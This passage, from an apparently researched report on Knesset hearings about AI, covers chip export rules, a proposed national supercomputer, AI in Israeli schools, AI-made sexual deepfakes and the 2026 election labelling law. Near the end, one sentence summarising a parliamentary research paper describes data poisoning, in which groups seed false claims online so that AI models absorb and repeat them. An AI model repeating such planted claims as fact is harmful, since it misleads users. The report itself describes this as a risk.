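Some of these numbers are doubtful. The quota covered 2025 to 2027, so by Katzir's own estimate it was roughly three times Israel's use. Sahar Millis, who runs an AI company and teaches at Reichman University, told him that the GPT-4 figure was wrong. Eliabayev said that nobody knew how many advanced chips there were in Israel, because nobody had needed to count them. But Katzir's conclusion still holds. Three years of purchases at his estimated rate, plus all the chips in Sobelman's computer, would come to fewer than 40,000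 chips. Lieutenant Colonel Elad Dvir, who handled AI for the defence establishment, also said that neither his ministry nor the country came close to such quantities.

The American rule therefore did little to settle the argument about the computer, which was about money and purpose. If Israeli companies will mostly build products on other people's models, Katzir's smaller machine is the sensible purchase. Sobelman's machine makes more sense as protection against losing access to foreign computing, a danger the rule had just made easier to imagine. But that protection would be partial at best, since the machine would run on American chips.

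According to Millis, a computer of the size Sobelman wanted would need staff as urgently as chips. He said that fewer than 100 people in Israel knew how to run a cluster of 15,000 chips, and that the best experts worked for large companies at salaries Israeli firms could not match.

### The case for lighter rules

Daniel Schreiber, a founder of the insurer Lemonade and chair of the Mosaic institute for AI policy, thought that Israel had missed its chance in chips and large models. He said that Microsoft alone planned to invest $80 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025. He saw room for Israeli companies in applications, the field Lemonade works in. Lemonade's AI sells all its policies and pays most claims within three seconds. He wanted permissive regulation and large orders from the government.

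His main example was Teva, the Israeli drug company. From the 1960s, he said, Israeli patent law protected the process of making a drug but not the drug itself. Teva could therefore make generic copies two to three years earlier than companies elsewhere, which he said helped it win market shares of up to 80%. Israel gave up the advantage when it aligned its law with world trade rules, but by then Teva was strong enough to do without it. Schreiber wanted Israel to create a similar advantage for AI, this time deliberately.

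The example shows that a small country can gain from a short legal head start, but it is a weaker argument for relaxing safety rules. Schreiber said the old patent law limited other drug companies' exclusive rights. He did not suggest that it let Teva test its medicines less. Permissive rules for driverless cars, another of his examples, would shift risk to people on Israeli roads.

His complaint about cars describes the problem more convincingly. He said that passengers in Los Angeles and Austin could order a driverless taxi, while Israeli regulation kept Tesla's self-driving system switched off, even though Israel is home to Mobileye, which develops such technology. The policy paper's preference for sectoral regulation does not help here, because it leaves every existing prohibition with the regulator who already enforces it.

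Schreiber also proposed that the government cut its budget by 25% in five years while doubling its level of service. He argued that ministries could reach a 5% target by making small cuts. Only a goal that looked almost impossible, he said, would force them to rebuild their work around AI and so become customers for Israeli companies. He cited an estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that AI could free 30% of government employees' time within five years. But freeing employees' time does not necessarily reduce spending, and salaries are only part of a budget that also pays for benefits and debt.

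In his video, Eisenberg supported Schreiber on using AI to shrink the civil service. He also called for one government body with the power to cut through regulation, and for an investment of tens of billions of shekels. He recorded the video before the Americans published their rule, and said he hoped Israel could lead the "second tier" of an American alliance.

### What the officials answered

Dvir had the most concrete plan. The rule would take effect only after 120 days, so the defence establishment would use that time to bring forward chip purchases scheduled for 2026 and 2027. It would also hold talks with the Americans, building on a declaration on the responsible military use of AI that Israel had signed. He hoped Israel would be placed in the top tier, or at least get an exemption for defence. Farkash-Hacohen pointed out that the declaration had not been enough to improve Israel's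 ranking, and Dvir agreed.

Yoav Zaks of the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, contradicted her about the Trusted Technologies group. He said that the group still existed and had been active until around the American election in November, and that his staff were trying to keep it going under the incoming Trump administration. She replied that, as she understood it, the group had made almost no progress. Zaks also said that he was preparing an overall picture of AI in Israel for the prime minister, and he asked Sobelman's institute to meet him in the coming weeks to help with practical recommendations. Farkash-Hacohen said that the session had produced at least one good result.

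The Foreign Ministry's Iris Ambor said a team from several ministries was working on the rule but had no conclusions yet. When Farkash-Hacohen asked whether the team really existed, Ambor said yes, "to my understanding". Yosef Gedalyahu of the Innovation Ministry said officials were still studying the document, which ran to more than 180 pages, and that talks had begun in Washington about moving Israel up a tier. These answers were reasonable two days after publication, but they did little to rebut the older complaint that nobody was in charge. Katzir said he represented eight government bodies, although he listed nine.

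The subcommittee discussed a request for 4 billion shekels without hearing from the Finance Ministry's budget division, which would have to find the money. When Farkash-Hacohen asked whether the division was present, someone told her that its representative was at the House Committee.

She nevertheless adopted most of what the outside witnesses had asked for. In her summing-up, she called on the government to reach the top American tier by the end of 2026, commit to 1,290 petaflops, pass a technology law and put one body in charge. She lowered Schreiber's figure for cutting the cost of public services from 25% to perhaps 20%. She took the idea of a fallback plan, in case the rule stayed in force, from Eliabayev. She acknowledged the disagreement with the Innovation Authority over the supercomputer, but her only answer to the objection about cost was that such investments return far more than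 they cost.

Ynetnews' *Left out of the future* gave a more one-sided account, quoting Farkash-Hacohen, Schreiber, Eisenberg and Dvir but omitting Katzir's reply. Tal Shahaf, one of the last witnesses, was a journalist at Ynet, Ynetnews' Hebrew parent, and had urged the government to aim higher.

### What became of the demands

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the American rule's requirements were due to apply, the US Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Sobelman had doubted that this would happen, but had warned that it would be a mistake to return to business as usual if it did. Ending the rule also ended its tiers, so the goal of reaching the top tier by the end of 2026 no longer applied.

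The demand for a single responsible body came closest to being met. The government created a National AI Directorate, headed by Erez Askal. At the January session, Shahaf had already told the subcommittee that the Prime Minister's Office was about to take over the field, and a week later Ynetnews named the investor Dovi Frances as a possible "AI czar". A national committee under Yaakov Nagel then drew up broader recommendations. The Jerusalem Post reported that at a Finance Ministry conference, Frances called for approval of a national headquarters under the Prime Minister's Office and of a supercomputing budget.

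The government also became more open about its existing plans. In 2023 Goldschmidt could find no full published outline of the National AI Program, but in April 2025 the program's partners published one, the Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). As of December 2026, no record has been found of a national technology law, a binding target for computing power or a decision to cut the cost of government by a fifth or a quarter.

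Sobelman was unhappy even with the more ambitious plans. The Nagel Committee's proposals were expensive and drew wide public criticism. Sobelman had asked the subcommittee for one of the world's most powerful computers, but ten months later, in *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, Sobelman and Genkin (2025) feared that the committee had preferred status symbols to steps that would advance the field.

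## Generative AI in schools, online harm and deepfakes

The full committee held a hearing on AI in schools on 11 February 2025, less than four weeks after the subcommittee's session on chips, and a hearing on online harm on 19 February. The protocols of these two hearings contain most of what the committee is known to have heard about fake sexual images, although neither hearing was called to discuss such images.

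### What the Education Ministry planned

The Education Ministry had declared 2025 its year of AI. Merav Zarbiv, the deputy director general in charge of technology, told the committee that the ministry wanted every pupil, teacher and principal to reach a basic level of competence. Protocol No. 58 records that 120,000 of the country's 200,000 teachers were in training and more than 50,000 had reached the basic level. Zarbiv had 50 million shekels in the ministry's base budget for the coming years, but said the figure was misleading because teacher training alone cost 90 million a year and half of that training now dealt with AI.

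Pupils learned from a chatbot called Q, which ran on Google's Gemini model and gave them short challenges in Hebrew or Arabic. Those who finished the challenges could move on to an open chat. Teachers had a separate tool that drafted lesson plans and presentations. More than 400 companies had supplied some 3,500 volunteer mentors, each asked to give a school at least ten hours. That summer, pupils would sit the first matriculation exam to include AI. They would answer the first part from their own knowledge and the second, harder part with the internet and an AI assistant.

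Tomer Simon of Microsoft told members about a World Bank study of his company's Copilot in Nigeria. He said pupils using it had closed two years of learning gaps in six weeks. Hujeirat asked whether Israeli children could then finish school in ten years instead of twelve. Simon said he would rather use the time to teach them more.

### Pupils' data and members' objections

Oz Shenhav of the Privacy Protection Authority praised the plan but said terms such as "personalised learning" worried him. Software can adapt to a child only by collecting information about that child. He feared that someone would use the data for other purposes. When Goldschmidt asked whether he meant leaks, use by third parties or use by the suppliers, he said he meant all three.

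Zarbiv said that the ministry deleted pupils' conversations on the authority's instructions and kept only their level of competence. But she said that staff could monitor what pupils wrote, and that the system locked children out for 24 hours if they repeatedly misbehaved. The ministry had changed the system the day before, after an opinion from the authority. Shenhav replied that the opinion had dealt with the chatbot's monitoring for signs of suicide risk, and that other questions were still open. The two were due to meet the next day.

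Yosef Gedalyahu, speaking for the Innovation Ministry's AI regulation centre, said that the Education Ministry was the first to produce a strategic plan for AI in its field. He named bias, discrimination and the division of work between teacher and machine as risks, and mentioned children who had harmed themselves after using chatbots. He proposed no new restrictions and thought it critical to bring AI into schools despite these risks. His centre was about to start a study with Tel Aviv University on rules that would make this easier.

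The members' objections were mostly about education. Moshe Tur-Paz, a former head of Jerusalem's education administration, warned against making AI a new golden calf, saying that people, not computers, educate children. Matti Sarfatti Harcavi, from the same opposition party, Yesh Atid, said that Israeli pupils were falling behind in reading, arithmetic and English, and that AI would not save them. Ari Bromberg of the national pupils' council, perhaps without meaning to, gave her some support when he described a friend who had not written an assignment in three years. The friend used one AI program to write the text, a second to check whether it looked machine-made and a third to rewrite it.

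Hujeirat repeatedly raised the situation in the Negev, where he said 100,000 people lived in unrecognised Bedouin villages without internet. Zarbiv answered that countries that had waited until every pupil had a computer had still done nothing. Where schools lacked equipment, her ministry sent printed games that taught the ideas behind AI. Hujeirat accepted the argument for starting early but asked for a written plan for the villages. He also asked Google why none of the three towns in its pilot course was Bedouin.

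Near the end, Aviad Steiner of Lokchim Achrayut, an organisation that promotes online safety, complained that nobody had mentioned the use of AI to make fake nude pictures. Two years earlier, he said, an Education Ministry inspector had contacted his group about a nine-year-old boy who had used an AI tool to publish such pictures of an eight-year-old girl. Steiner asked for online safety lessons from kindergarten to the end of school, better free filtering by internet providers and compulsory age checks on pornographic sites. Those checks might keep children away from pornography, but they would not stop a child from using an image tool on another site.

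Hujeirat said he shared these concerns and asked the ministry to teach pupils about tools outside the school system. Zarbiv said it already did. In his formal conclusions, Hujeirat covered budgets, the Negev, critical thinking and the role of teachers, and promised a follow-up session, but he did not mention fake images or pupils' data.

### The hearing on online harm

The Knesset's *Protocol No. 61 of the Science and Technology Committee* (2025) records another brief discussion of fake images. Neta Gori of the Association of Rape Crisis Centers listed AI-made nude pictures and videos among the sexual harms that teenagers now met online. She said that pupils often did not understand that such acts were illegal. Sunny Kalev of the Privacy Protection Authority said that anyone could download an app and make a harmful deepfake from someone's photographs. His authority had published a document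 explaining why this violates privacy, which gave victims a legal basis for action. He thought the Knesset should discuss the subject. Google's Liat Glazer said that users had to learn to examine images critically, whether the danger was sexual harassment or disinformation. Nobody raised voice cloning, the use of AI to imitate a real person's voice.

The discussion of enforcement was mostly about real images. Israel was one of the first countries to make distributing intimate images without consent a sexual offence, under what Israelis call the Videos Law. Gori evidently thought the law also covered AI images, and Kalev relied on privacy law, but no one explained which provision would apply to an AI-generated nude image.

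The officials described what they could do under existing law.

| Body | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 105, the national child-protection hotline | Take reports day and night, open criminal files and refer children to free online therapy | Deals only with minors |
| State Attorney's Office | Ask platforms to remove illegal content | Depends on the police for cases and evidence |
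| Privacy Protection Authority | Take complaints and enforce the law on databases | Has no powers under the Videos Law |
| Education Ministry | Teach online safety and require schools to stop abuse | Relies largely on schools' own reports |

The hotline, led by the police and the National Security Ministry, handled more than 9,500 incidents in 2024, about a third of them sexual offences. Its deputy commander, Michal Koren, said the police dealt with every complaint about distributed images but could not always reach everyone who had passed them on. Many offenders were also too young to prosecute. Criminal responsibility in Israel begins at 12, so the boy in Steiner's story could not have faced charges.

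Sarfatti Harcavi asked several times what the police did for adult victims but got no answer. Koren said she did not know, and although the committee's director had invited the police, the only officer present came from the children's hotline. Gori said that the police had opened 367 files under the Videos Law in 2023 and that prosecutors had reported 13 convictions in 2024. Because the years differ, these figures cannot be used to calculate a conviction rate, and they do not show how many cases involved AI.

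Itai Gohar of the State Attorney's Office said his team, which asks platforms to take down content, handled more than 150,000 items a year, mostly incitement and support for terrorism. The team approaches a platform only if the content breaks both criminal law and the platform's own terms, and the state has a public interest in asking. The same system could deal with sexual images, but the police sent him few such cases, and he thought there was room for improvement.

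The platforms mainly described their own efforts. TikTok's Lior Weintraub said the company had removed 1.46 million videos in Israel in a year. Idan Ring of the Israel Internet Association, which runs a helpline for victims, replied that Israelis could not judge such claims because Israeli law, unlike European law, did not require platforms to report on their work.

Hujeirat took up that point and asked Google, Meta and TikTok for a yearly report on how they protected children in Israel. He said the committee did not want to turn to legislation yet, but about a minute later he called on the government to promote legislation and supervision of social networks. He also asked prosecutors how many of the sexual offences against minors had led to indictments and convictions. Deepfakes were again missing from the conclusions.

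The AI subcommittee's session on wartime deepfakes is the only hearing in the surviving record that either body devoted to deepfakes. The record shows no hearings on fake sexual images or voice cloning.

### The election labelling law of 2026

The Knesset legislated on deepfakes in a different committee, prompted by the 2026 election. As the election approached, Eitan Ginzburg, from Farkash-Hacohen's party, asked the Central Elections Committee, which runs national elections, to adopt protective measures, according to ynetnews' *AI disinformation and foreign meddling*. In late June the Constitution, Law and Justice Committee took up a bill by its chair, Simcha Rothman, that set special arrangements for the vote. Much of the bill dealt with the security situation and voters still evacuated from their homes, but one part dealt with AI.

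The bill would require a prominent label on campaign material if someone had used digital means to create or edit a person, place, event, document or object in it so that the result could pass for a genuine record. Tova Tzimuki (2026) reports in *The Big Fear in the Coming Election Campaign* that "digital means" covered any software able to produce or change content, including AI. The head of the elections committee would decide how the label would look, with the committee's approval. Rothman consulted the Hebrew language expert Avshalom Kor and proposed a new Hebrew term for deepfakes, *nehazut amuka*, roughly "deep semblance".

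Dean Livne, the elections committee's acting director general, told members on 29 June that anyone with a phone could now make a picture of him voting for a particular party, or a message in which he announced that the polls had closed. The second example is more worrying, because a false announcement on election day can keep people at home before anyone corrects it. According to Gabbay, he also warned that campaigners analysed people's conversations and personal details to send them propaganda that changed their minds without their noticing. Labelling AI-generated content does little to prevent this kind of targeting.

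Members disagreed mainly about how far the duty should reach. Rothman wanted the text to refer to deepfakes because breaking the rule would be a criminal offence, and looser wording might cover editing that campaigns had used for years. Karine Elharrar, Vladimir Beliak and Oz Haim wanted a penalty large enough to make the duty enforceable. Erez Malul wanted to distinguish between a party's flattering film about itself and a fabrication about an opponent. His distinction matches the likely harm better than Rothman's, but it would have left voters unable to tell whether a cheering crowd in a party's own film was real.

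The Knesset probably passed the bill in less than three weeks. On 29 June the committee was still preparing it for its first reading, and the Knesset finished its work on 18 July, according to Friedman, Sigawi and colleagues (2026), in *The 25th Knesset in Numbers*. Israelinfo's *Elections Committee Orders Labels on AI Campaigning* (2026) reports that the labelling duty took effect on 26 July under a law passed on the elections committee's initiative.

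Noam Sohlberg, the Supreme Court justice who heads the elections committee, issued the detailed rules. The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES* says the rules covered material first published from 26 July onward. A video had to show the notice for as long as the altered content was on screen. An audio recording had to include a spoken notice at the beginning and the end, so the rules covered cloned voices, which the February 2025 hearing had overlooked. Uses of AI that nobody would mistake for real documentation needed no notice.

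Sohlberg's rules allowed a party to publish a fabricated picture of a rival as long as it carried the label. After Likud's social media accounts posted a fabricated AI image of the opposition politicians Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, the Israel Democracy Institute's *National Elections 2026* called for urgent steps to prohibit the use of such material against opponents.

### What the Knesset's researchers found

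Goldschmidt and Yael Levy Ariel of the Research and Information Center had briefed the Constitution Committee on foreign law. They said most countries with rules required disclosure of AI content rather than banning it. The European Union also required large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. The United States had no federal rule, and its states differed on whether to ban or label deepfakes, how long before a vote the rules should apply, whether to exempt satire and whether to require proof of intent to deceive.

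Their research paper on AI and elections came out in July. In Kahan's summary, they warned that a freely available language model could run thousands of fake accounts that write fluent Hebrew and argue like real people. They cited studies in which a short conversation with a chatbot changed voters' political views more than a television advertisement did. They also described data poisoning, in which foreign or local groups spread false claims online so that AI models absorb and repeat them as facts.

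These findings show the main weakness of the new law. Its labels apply only to content that looks like a record of something real, so they don't cover a fake account's written arguments or a chatbot's false answers. Achiya Schatz of the Israeli disinformation monitor FakeReporter made a similar criticism in *It Is Possible to Spot a Fake Video* (2026), two days after the rules took effect. Schatz called labelling an important step but wanted much broader regulation, because AI could also find individual voters' weaknesses and tailor campaigns to them.

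### Why the bill went to another committee

The Knesset's rules of procedure assign subjects to each standing committee, and a bill normally goes to the committee responsible for the law it would change. The technology involved matters much less. If members disagree about which committee should get a bill, the House Committee decides. Rothman's bill changed the rules for a national election, which are the Constitution Committee's responsibility, so it would have gone there even if all its provisions had been about AI.

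Other uses of AI are divided among committees in the same way. Prosecutors sent their conviction figures under the Videos Law to the Committee on the Status of Women, and the Health Committee discussed AI in medicine. This left the Science and Technology Committee with subjects that cut across ministries, such as research, infrastructure and the government's general AI policy. It could also notice problems before another committee had a bill on them. It had such a chance in February 2025, when Kalev asked the Knesset to discuss deepfakes. Goldschmidt was on the attendance list that morning, and sixteen months later he was advising the Constitution Committee on how to regulate deepfakes.
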